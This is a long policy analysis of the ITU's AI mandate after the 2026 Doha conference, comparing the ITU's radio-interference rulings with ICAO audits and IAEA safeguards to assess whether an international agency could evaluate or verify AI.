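The UN General Assembly reviewed the WSIS settlement in December 2025. Until then, the Internet Governance Forum had depended on mandates of five or ten years that governments had to renew. The review made the forum permanent, under the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and reaffirmed the multistakeholder model. The Internet Society said a central question for Doha was whether ITU resolutions would follow the review's approach or expand the agency's authority.

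The ITU's members arrived at the Doha conference still arguing about the telecommunication treaty that had split them in 2012. The ITU periodically reviews this treaty under Resolution 146, and earlier expert groups had failed to agree on whether to revise it. The latest group finished its review before the conference, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. On 7 November, two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed amending Resolution 146 to change the review process.

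Some other proposals were to reopen negotiations, and some were to end the reviews. EU ministers had already agreed in June to oppose a new treaty conference or a comprehensive revision, according to the Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). The Internet Society also opposed these, fearing another split. CircleID reports that the ITU's closing announcement gives no details of how the dispute ended.

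There is a decent case for revising a treaty whose older version dates from 1988. But fourteen years of reviews have not persuaded the opponents, and states still spend time and attention on the 2012 dispute. Negotiating an AI treaty through the same conferences would involve many of the same delegates, and some would search the text closely for hidden claims to authority over the internet.

### Resolution 214

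The ITU's main AI mandate came out of a Western initiative. According to CircleID, the 2022 resolution combined a joint draft by the United States and Canada with a European one. The title of the European draft, CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), limited its purpose to supporting telecommunications and ICTs. USCIB, which represents American companies in international bodies, listed the AI resolution among those of keen interest to its members and supported many of the conference's outcomes.

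ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), gives the organisation two main tasks, both to be done "within its mandate and core competencies". The first is to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", including studies, information-sharing and training on how AI can make networks more efficient. The second is to encourage the kind of networks that AI needs.

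So the resolution clearly covers an operator that wants AI to predict which of its phone masts will fail, or a ministry that wants to know what broadband capacity a hospital needs to use AI. The resolution also supports AI for Good and tells the Secretary-General to look for ways to cooperate with other organisations. It acknowledges that UNESCO, the OECD and the joint committee of ISO and IEC, among others, already work on AI principles and standards.

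Evaluation, verification and safety do not appear in the resolution. Standards appear only in the passage about other organisations' work, which is odd given how many AI standards the ITU has produced. The word "challenges" occurs twice without explanation. Read strictly, the resolution gives no basis for testing whether a model can deceive its users.

The ITU has not read its AI mandate very strictly. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups its AI activities under three headings, "Solutions and Knowledge", "Skills and Capacity", and "Standards and Policy". The general benchmark for foundation models, F.748.44, also goes well beyond making networks efficient. The ITU could defend the benchmark on the ground that a foundation model is a form of ICT. Members evidently accepted it, or at least didn't object enough to stop it.

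### The 2024 and 2025 resolutions

The standards sector's assembly adopted its own AI resolution in New Delhi in October 2024. It is also called Resolution 101, because each ITU conference numbers its resolutions separately, but it is unrelated to the Plenipotentiary's Resolution 101 on the internet protocol. The new resolution partly fills the gap in Resolution 214 by supporting standards work on AI, but again only on AI that supports telecommunications and ICTs.

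A more ambitious Asia-Pacific common proposal, APT's *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, would have created a resolution "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Its lead contact was Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, who also worked on the vehicle recognition standard, and the supporting contacts came from India, Malaysia and Iran. Its subject suggests that the sponsors wrote it for the standards assembly. If so, the goal of safety and trustworthiness was dropped from the title before the text was adopted.

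Even this proposal was only about AI in telecommunications. It might have covered a network-control system that wrongly cuts off emergency calls, but it would have been hard to extend to a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen. Still, China was willing to lead work on AI safety at the ITU and India was willing to help, so the idea has not come only from Western campaigners.

In 2025 the ITU's development conference adopted an AI resolution proposed by Egypt. It requires the development sector to provide technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries. MEA Tech Watch reports that Egypt secured consensus after addressing concerns from regional groups and individual countries. The outlet calls the resolution a "binding recommendation", but an ITU resolution of this kind directs the organisation's own work and does not bind national AI policy.

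Training officials is useful because a government that can't tell a good AI test from a bad one can make little use of an international evaluator's report. But hardly anyone objects to training, so the easy passage of resolutions on it is weak evidence that states would approve something intrusive.

### Six proposals for Doha

Six proposals to revise Resolution 214 reached the Doha conference. They came from the United States, the African group, the European group, the Arab states, Australia, and China jointly with India and Viet Nam. In CircleID, Rutkowski describes the American text as the outlier and the other five as modest.

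The oddest American change was to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". "What's In A Name?", by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), explains that an executive order of 29 September had told US agencies to use the new term for all AI, without changing the legal definition. In an international text this would have caused confusion, because most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Delegates from other countries could reasonably have asked whether the text still covered ordinary programs, such as those that manage phone traffic.

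The other American changes mattered more. According to Rutkowski, they would have removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The effect of such a ban would depend on how broadly people read "governance". A standard for the format of an AI agent's digital certificate would probably be allowed. But the ITU's new group on AI agents also plans frameworks for keeping humans in control of financial transactions and critical infrastructure, which an American delegate could call governance. Even a product benchmark might fall under the ban if regulators started to rely on it.

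The American side has a reasonable argument for tight limits. Other bodies already write AI principles, the ITU's expertise is in networks, and vague mandates tend to grow. The Internet Society, which disagrees with Washington on many other issues, also wanted the ITU's AI studies to stay within its technical remit and avoid duplicating work elsewhere. But a limit on scope would have been enough to address these concerns. A ban on a whole category of work would also stop the ITU from doing things it may be well placed to do, such as helping a small country's regulator understand a test report.

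The EU's agreed positions are a good guide to what the sponsors of the European proposal wanted, since the EU coordinates mainly through CEPT, the European group. The Council of the EU supported continued ITU work with other UN agencies on trustworthy and human-centred AI for sustainable development, citing AI for Good as an example. It wanted ITU outputs to fit with regulation such as the EU's AI Act. It also insisted that the ITU keep within its mandate and avoid overlap with other organisations. These positions are friendlier to regulation than the American text, but they include no request for the ITU to test frontier models.

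The African and European texts had the most potential votes behind them. China partnered with India, which is notable because the two governments are often rivals. The five proposals were not a united front, but if Rutkowski's description is right, no government or regional group used Resolution 214 to ask for an international inspectorate. The fight in Doha was over whether the ITU could keep doing roughly what it already did.

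### Washington and global AI governance

The American text reflected wider US policy. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. He argued that AI could not lead to a better future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The proposal for Doha applied the same view to the ITU's rules nine months later.

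American reluctance predates the Trump administration. When a UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, Devex reported that the Biden administration had discouraged the UN's ambitions. The advisers themselves thought it premature to pursue a more controversial idea, an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, which Secretary-General Guterres had spoken favourably of in 2023. A change of president might therefore soften American policy without producing support for inspections.

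The rejection also has limits. Two American academics and two Chinese experts sit on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to The Republic. American companies take part in ITU standards work and AI for Good. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. By then, governments and technology leaders agreed that testing and oversight were needed but disagreed about who should set the rules, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

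Senior ITU officials do not expect governments to settle this soon. Deputy Secretary-General Tomas Lamanauskas considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable for now. By Stokel-Walker's account, he told the July summit that "national frameworks applied globally" would fill the gap, together with company policies that reach users wherever they live. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said at the same summit that getting all the UN's members to agree was almost impossible.

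Lamanauskas has some interest in this view, since the ITU's strength is voluntary standards, which look more important when people are pessimistic about treaties. It is still a striking admission from the second-ranking official of an organisation built on treaties. If this view is right, a user in Kenya may depend on a safety decision made in California or Beijing, with no international body to appeal to.

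### What the Doha text allows

The adopted version of Resolution 214 would show whether the American ban succeeded, but it isn't public as of early December 2026. CircleID reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November for authorised users only. The public has only the closing announcement and news stories based on it.

According to the announcement, which Gibson reproduces, members agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". They would support international AI standards and best practices to make ICTs more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

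The announcement gives standards and security more prominence than the 2022 resolution did. If the adopted text matches it, work on F.748.44 and on protecting AI systems from attack now has firmer support. But the link to ICTs remains, and the announcement contains nothing about governance, ethics, evaluation or dangerous abilities.

This wording leaves open whether the United States won its ban, accepted softer limits or dropped the demand. The conference's consensus is little help in deciding which, because a government can join a consensus after winning a concession or after deciding that a text is harmless. A compromise without an explicit ban seems most likely, given how isolated the American proposal was, but that is a guess. The announcement does make it unlikely that Doha gave the ITU a large new role in AI safety, because the organisation would have had good reason to advertise one.

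### Whether evaluation or verification fits

The ITU's mandate clearly covers some AI evaluation, such as writing methods for testing AI that manages a phone network and helping members use them. General product tests fit the mandate less comfortably, but the ITU already publishes them, and lawyers give some weight to members' practice when they interpret an organisation's treaty.

Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are a harder case. Attacks travel over networks, and the Plenipotentiary has given the ITU a role in cybersecurity through Resolution 130. But that resolution limits the ITU to technical and development work and excludes national defence, national security and cybercrime. A shared method for recording how well a model breaks into a practice network might count as technical work. Testing whether an unreleased American model could shut down a power grid would very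 probably count as national security, at least to the US government.

Biological weapons, deception and loss of control are even further from the ITU's mandate. A model's answers reach users over a network, but that is a poor argument that the ITU may study whether the model helps make a virus, because the same reasoning would put banking, medicine and most of modern life under the ITU.

The International Court of Justice considered the limits of an agency's mandate in 1996, when it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be legal. The court reasoned that the organisation's treaty let it deal with the effects of such weapons on health, but that the legality of their use was a different matter. It held that specialised agencies have only the powers their members give them, expressly or by implication, and that the UN system divides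 up the work. On this reasoning, the ITU could study what AI does to networks but would need a much stronger legal basis to judge the general dangers of a frontier model.

An opposing government would be more likely to cite the precedent in a meeting, as a respectable reason to block the work, than to take the ITU to court. Members could respond with an explicit Plenipotentiary resolution on evaluation. If nobody objected, the legal doubts might not matter much, and companies could then choose to submit their models. However, the American proposal for Doha suggests that somebody would object.

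The ITU's current mandate does not cover verification, and a resolution would not be enough to change this, because it cannot oblige states to admit inspectors. States would have to accept that duty in a treaty, either by amending the ITU's constitution or by writing a separate agreement that named the ITU as inspector. A separate agreement would avoid a long fight over the constitution's wording, but the ITU's members would still have to let the ITU take on the role, and the states with the most advanced AI models would have to sign.

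## What the ITU does when a state breaks its radio rules

The ITU already administers one treaty, the Radio Regulations, with duties that a state can plainly break. The regulations divide up the radio spectrum and forbid harmful interference, which means endangering a safety service such as aircraft navigation, or seriously degrading or repeatedly interrupting any other service that follows the rules. Under the ITU constitution, member states "are bound to abide" by these regulations (quoted in Jakhu, 2013, *Satellite Interference and Space Sustainability*). Even military stations, which the constitution otherwise leaves free, must prevent harmful interference "so far as possible".

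The ITU hears complaints about breaches of its radio rules and can find that a named government has broken them. It sends no inspectors, and this complaints process is the closest it comes to verification.

### From a filing to a complaint

A state that wants to operate a satellite sends a filing to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the permanent staff of the ITU's radio sector. The filing gives the orbit, frequencies and signal strength. The Bureau checks it against the treaty and publishes it, so that other states can object if they expect interference. The states concerned then negotiate, perhaps agreeing to point a beam elsewhere. The operator normally has seven years to start using the frequencies. The Bureau records them in the Master International Frequency Register, and later users have to avoid interfering with the uses already recorded.

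A state that suffers harmful interference reports it to the government it thinks is responsible, giving times, frequencies and measurements. The two governments are supposed to settle the matter themselves. If they can't, the Bureau can press the other government to cooperate, help identify the source and report to the Radio Regulations Board. The Board's 12 elected members meet about three times a year. They can interpret the rules, make findings and recommendations, and refer a problem to the World Radiocommunication Conference, which revises the Radio Regulations every three or four years. States can also go to arbitration, although arbitration seems to have played no part in the cases below.

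The ITU has no network of monitoring stations of its own, so national regulators and satellite operators do most of the measuring. An operator can often trace a jammer to a fairly small area by comparing how the jamming signal arrives through two neighbouring satellites.

The method works well when both governments cooperate. ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) describes a case in which the United Kingdom had reported interference on 15,295 kHz, a shortwave frequency. China monitored the frequency and heard only the BBC's English broadcast. The UK had checked it every day since 26 March 2026 and found it clear, and the Board thanked both governments.

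### The jamming traced to Iran

Eutelsat, a French satellite operator, began appealing in May 2009 for an end to deliberate jamming from Iran, according to TV Tech's *Eutelsat Condemns Jamming of Broadcasts From Iran*. Iran Times reported major transmission problems at the BBC, Deutsche Welle, Voice of America and Radio Farda after Iran's election that June. Such jamming usually works by aiming a strong signal at the satellite, on the frequency that carries the programme up from the ground. The satellite then relays the noise to viewers in every country it serves.

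France complained to the ITU on Eutelsat's behalf. *ITU Radio Regulations Board urges Iran to end interference* (2010) records that on 26 March 2010 the Board determined that Eutelsat satellites at four orbital positions were receiving harmful interference, apparently of a prohibited kind. According to Iran Times, the Board relied on French measurements and said it had confidence in the techniques used. Iran did not admit to causing the interference but promised to investigate.

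The Board then urged Iran "to continue its effort in locating the source of interference", according to Reuters, as quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat. By treating Iran as a helpful investigator, the Board gave it an easy way to stop without admitting responsibility. Iran didn't take it, and interference with international broadcasts increased from September 2011, according to *New Pressure on Jammers of International Broadcasts* (2012), a statement by the BBG, the American agency that ran Voice of America.

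The broadcasters campaigned for stronger rules, and the 2012 radio conference agreed to a change. The amended rule requires a government that learns of a breach by a station under its jurisdiction to establish the facts and take the necessary action. TV Tech's *EBU backs ITU move against hostile satellite jamming* presented the change as giving governments greater licence to tackle jamming, but when a government is itself doing the jamming, the rule makes that same government responsible for acting.

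The ITU's document list shows that France and Iran were both still submitting documents on the case to the Board for its first meeting of 2013, three years after its decision. By then Eutelsat was planning to protect itself, at its own expense, by putting an interference-reduction system on a satellite due for launch in 2015, according to Jakhu.

### Iran's complaint about Starlink

In March 2023 the Board considered a complaint from Iran about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink was working inside the country through small terminals that Iran said people had imported illegally. The rules largely supported Iran's complaint. A private transmitter needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates, and the state that filed the satellite system with the ITU must, "to the extent practicable", limit service to licensed terminals. Norway had filed the system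 in this case, although SpaceX is an American company.

ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* reports that Norway had not answered the Bureau's letter of 1 June 2023 by the time the Board next met, and that the Board asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately. De Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* dates that request to 27 October. According to the ITU document, both governments replied that Starlink's contracts and account checks already restricted where people could use the service. The United States added that no operator could practicably verify the location of every terminal.

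The Board countered that users in Iran were receiving a warning message in English and Persian, so the system could apparently locate them. It also noted that Starlink had cut off unlicensed terminals in several other countries. According to a Space Intel Report headline, this took 24 hours in Uganda.

In March 2025 the Board concluded that there was evidence of unauthorised transmissions and that Norway had to act even if Iran had not located each terminal. Norway was unwilling to force its operator to comply unless the rules explicitly required it. The United States rejected the Board's interpretation and later argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

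Publicity was the main pressure the Board had left. In November 2025 it told the Bureau to publish a web page about the case, despite concerns from Norway and the United States. In March 2026 it found that Norway's actions did not comply with the rules, but that the Board had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequencies over this breach. It decided to include the problem in its report to the 2027 radio conference.

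Iran asked again for a suspension. At the meeting that ended on 3 July 2026, the Board repeated that it had no such power and again urged Norway and the United States to act. Neither country had replied to Iran's latest submission. In October Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

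Norway's legal argument has some basis, since the Board itself described the duty to use every available means as "implied". Many people will also sympathise with Iranians who use Starlink to get around censorship. But governments that break a rule often believe they have a good reason, and a verification body would have to deal with them anyway. The case also shows how much it matters which state has the duty. The Board held that the United States had no obligations as Norway's "associated administration", and later pointed out that the United States had also filed satellite systems supporting Starlink. An AI treaty that assigned duties by place of registration could similarly let companies choose which government is responsible for them.

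### The complaints against Russia

In 2024 Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained that Russia was disrupting satellite television and navigation signals. The ITU called the interference "extremely worrisome and unacceptable", The Record reported. The Board told Russia to "immediately cease any deliberate action" against other countries' frequencies, according to Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024). The article named the Russian territory of Kaliningrad as one source of the interference. A Kremlin spokesperson denied knowing of any problem, according to heise online's *Sweden reports Russian jamming against Astra satellites*.

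Eight countries filed another complaint on 17 March 2025, backed by 17 other EU states and the UK, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU states and Ukraine report Russia's interference with satellites to the UN* (2025). By mid-2026 Lithuania was still reporting interference with satellite navigation, and with mobile networks near Kaliningrad. The Board noted that Russia had not responded to these reports and urged Russia to prevent the transmissions. Lithuania also led a proposal for stronger measures at the Doha conference, according to h.ua's *Росія змагається за дві керівні посади в Міжнародному союзі електрозв'язку* (2026).

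At the same 2026 meeting, the Board considered Russia's complaint about interference with its Yamal 402 satellite. Russian monitoring had traced the interference to Ukraine. The Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules and to investigate if the interference continued. Russia evidently still finds the procedure useful. It also ran a candidate for the Board in November 2026, who lost with 58 votes, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

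### What a state can lose

The ITU's one real sanction is to delete frequencies from the register, but it uses this mainly against states that leave them idle. In 2026 the Bureau asked China to prove that the satellite network BLMIT-1 was still operating. China did not answer the request or two reminders, and the Board ordered the network's frequencies deleted.

The Board is also strict about deadlines. At the same meeting, Australia asked for two more years to bring frequencies into use because its operator's new satellite was late. The Board refused, saying the operator had knowingly chosen a risky design. Thailand, Oman, Italy and Liechtenstein also asked for more time, and the Board wanted better evidence from all four before deciding.

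These governments send contracts and construction schedules to Geneva because only the ITU's register can give them what they want. The ITU can therefore demand evidence that a satellite exists, but it can only ask a government to stop misusing its transmitters.

### Why radio rules mostly hold

Ordinary interference hurts both sides, which is a better explanation than the threat of punishment for why most radio services work across most borders. If two neighbouring countries put television stations on the same frequency, viewers near the border may be unable to watch either. Once the countries agree on separate frequencies, neither gains by moving back to the shared one. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and an agreement that solves one is largely self-enforcing.

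The register adds to the incentive. A recorded frequency helps an operator plan and raise money for a satellite that may last fifteen years, and its value depends on other countries respecting the record. Governments also know they will need their neighbours' cooperation again. The system kept some of its value for Iran even during this year's hostilities. From 28 February 2026, the Bureau treated Iran as objecting to every new filing that might affect it, apparently because Iran was not sending its own objections.

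Self-interest can also restrain deliberate jamming. After meeting Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, Israel pledged to transmit interfering signals only against imminent threats to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. There had been no further complaints when the Board reviewed the case, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*. This is encouraging, but the pledge only limited the jamming, and the neighbours involved were willing to talk.

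Italy is an exception, because it has no war to explain its behaviour. Its FM stations have long interfered with stations in neighbouring countries. In 2026 the Board said that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to follow a regional frequency agreement, and expressed deep disappointment at the lack of progress. Italian stations benefit from using the extra frequencies, while much of the harm falls on foreign listeners. Self-enforcement weakens when those who benefit from breaking the rules avoid much of the harm. It can disappear in deliberate jamming, where the aim is to disrupt the other side's service.

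### Limits on AI training

Suppose states agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one AI model. In a simplified account, a government that cares only about its own advantage breaks the limit if its expected gain *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss that follows detection. If the loss is 10 units and the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the government cheats only if it expects to gain more than 9 units. If the chance is 10 per cent, it cheats for any expected gain above 1 unit.

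Radio interference is likely to be detected because the victim's service stops working, whereas a forbidden AI training run interrupts nobody's service. Satellites may spot a large data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A state could also gain a lot by breaking the limit, since a more capable model may bring commercial and military advantages, especially if rivals are complying. Interference from a jammer ends when somebody switches it off, but a trained model remains after the training run stops and is easy to copy.

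Self-interest could help to sustain a training limit if governments believed that a model above the limit might escape human control. They would then fear their own training runs as well as their rivals', *G* could be negative, and the limit would be more like a radio agreement. But each government would have to believe this about its own laboratories, and many would probably trust their own precautions more than anyone else's. Even a government that was willing to hold back might cheat if it suspected that others were cheating, so governments would first need good evidence that the others were complying.

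In other AI safety work, countries' incentives are more like those in ordinary radio. Countries that use the same format for incident reports can read each other's warnings, and a country gains little by secretly using a different one. Countries would have less incentive to comply with a duty to report incidents.

### Authority, competence and access

The Board has real legal authority because it applies a binding treaty and can find against a government that disagrees. It was independent enough to find against Norway over American objections. A similar public finding on AI would be useful even without a penalty, because other governments could use it to justify their own measures. But a state willing to ignore the finding could carry on, as Norway has done for more than three years.

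The radio record is also good evidence that the Bureau can process complicated filings and that the Board can tell a plausible engineering excuse from a weak one. Neither has had to build its own measuring network or test a system whose owner might be hiding its capabilities. An AI evaluator could adopt the Board's practice of giving detailed reasons, but it would need different experts and far more equipment.

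The comparison between radio and AI is weakest on access to evidence. Radio signals leave the territory of the state that sends them, so France could measure Iranian jamming without Iran's permission. In the Starlink case, the best evidence of the terminals' locations was in the company's own system, and the Board had to rely on Iran's tests, public reports and a warning message on users' screens. A board enforcing a limit on AI training would need records of what a company's chips had been doing, and a company that broke the limit would have no reason to reveal it.

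## How other international agencies audit and inspect

Some international organisations check on their members much more actively than the ITU does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into nuclear sites and chemical plants. Of the three, only ICAO is a UN specialised agency, and its record is good evidence that such an agency can publicly criticise its members.

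### ICAO's audits of regulators

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for civil aviation, and each state must apply them or declare where its own rules differ. For about fifty years nobody checked systematically whether states complied. ICAO's assembly then made audits compulsory, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in 1999. States agree to the terms in a memorandum with ICAO, so the programme needed no new treaty.

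ICAO audits national aviation regulators rather than aircraft. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* describes the programme as focusing on a state's "capability in providing safety oversight". Auditors check whether the country has adequate aviation laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors follow up on the faults they find. The auditors may visit an airline to see if the regulator's files match what happens there, but they don't certify its planes.

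They work through a standard list of several hundred questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The result is the effective implementation score:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 560 satisfactory answers to 800 applicable questions scores 70 per cent. It then writes a plan to correct the faults, and ICAO can send a team to confirm the corrections. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and a team returned in April 2026 to check its progress. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports a new score of 91.45 per cent.

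ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* gives a global average score of 68.67 per cent for those years, and only 56.05 per cent for accident investigation. Audits are infrequent. ICAO counted 97 activities over the three years, including workshops and off-site checks, and postponed ten more at the request of states. Even if all 97 had been full audits of different countries, ICAO would need about six years to cover its 193 members at that rate.

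The score is also a rough measure, because a missing regulation can count as much as a missing inspectorate. According to Asian Aviation, countries were weakest in 2025 at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuing inspections. A country can't fix those weaknesses by passing a law. A good score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. The United States scores well above the average, but its regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people.

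### How a red flag costs money

Sometimes auditors find that a regulator is letting an airline or other operator keep its licence without meeting the minimum requirements. If this creates an immediate risk to international flights, ICAO calls it a "significant safety concern". In the memorandum, states accept that ICAO will publish their audit results and put a red flag against any such concern they don't address quickly.

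According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), the heads of national aviation authorities overcame "strong reservations" before agreeing to the publication of audit results. Releasing a summary became compulsory in March 2008.

ICAO warned Thailand in March 2015 that it had 90 days to fix its oversight of airlines, then gave it a red flag in June, according to GantNews. Thai Airways replied that its own standards were of the highest level. That was possible, because ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that a concern about a state doesn't necessarily mean its airlines or aircraft are deficient. The US aviation regulator nevertheless downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which limited Thai airlines' flights to American airports, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. Thailand hired British experts, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. The United States did not restore Thailand's rating until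 2025.

ICAO's audit findings have force because other governments can act on them. ICAO cannot close an airport to anyone, but governments control landing rights, and the Chicago Convention obliges them to recognise a foreign licence only if it meets the minimum standards. A poor audit is therefore a respectable reason to refuse. The ITU's finding against Norway over Starlink had no comparable effect, because no other government had an easy way to penalise Norway.

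This pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign markets. When Thailand received its red flag, twelve other states had one, including Nepal, Malawi, Uruguay and Kazakhstan, but none was a major aviation power.

ICAO keeps its separate audits of aviation security confidential, because details of a gap could help an attacker. An AI agency could likewise publish its judgement of a national regulator but withhold the methods that defeated a model's safeguards.

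### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. By June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary offers (Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

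A state first declares its facilities and its nuclear material. Inspectors compare each building with its declared design. They then count fuel rods and containers, measure what is in them, and check the results against the declaration and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

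Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 kilograms left. If IAEA inspectors measure 109.5, the half-kilogram difference might be due to theft, residue in the pipes or measurement error. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material between visits. In 2023 the agency maintained 1,376 cameras, verified 26,000 seals and spent 14,302 days on verification in the field.

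IAEA inspectors judge how much missing nuclear material matters by its "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the fissile part of highly enriched uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA (2025)).

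The main output of IAEA safeguards is an annual conclusion about each state. For 2024, the agency reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 had an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, and it gives the agency too few rights to reach a conclusion.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly verified its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. But Iraq was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers there, and within months the agency uncovered a large weapons programme.

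The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it declares more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and relevant research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. By mid-2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, but not in 47 others that had safeguards agreements. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the safeguards in Iraq.

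### A board with reserved seats

The IAEA's Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its agreement. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing board gives seats to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". A text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), reserved nine such seats, plus one for the most advanced member in each region that the nine did not cover. The number of seats in the first group later rose from nine to ten. The General Conference of all members elects the rest of the board.

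Each board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR text. A similar board for AI would guarantee the United States and China a place in every decision, which the ITU's conferences cannot meaningfully do. Countries without frontier models would have reason to complain, but they could still elect members and outvote the leading states.

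Politics still affects the board despite its reserved seats. According to an opinion piece in InDepthNews, the board has become factional, and most members' representatives are diplomats who bring outside conflicts with them.

If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and refers the case to the Security Council. The agency itself can cut off its assistance or suspend a member's privileges. Trade sanctions are up to the Security Council or individual governments.

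### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* in June 2025, Grossi said that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's bombing campaign began that morning, and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

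The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

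When the bombing started, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to check any of this material for 17 months, and its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

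The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). The Western sponsors admitted that the Statute had required this since the 2025 finding, and that the board had delayed a "mandatory action" for over a year to give Iran more chances (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)).

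Russia and China lost the board vote in Vienna but can veto new measures in the Security Council, so such measures are unlikely. After the board's previous referral, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) treats the old resolutions as back in force since September 2025, a position Russia and China reject.

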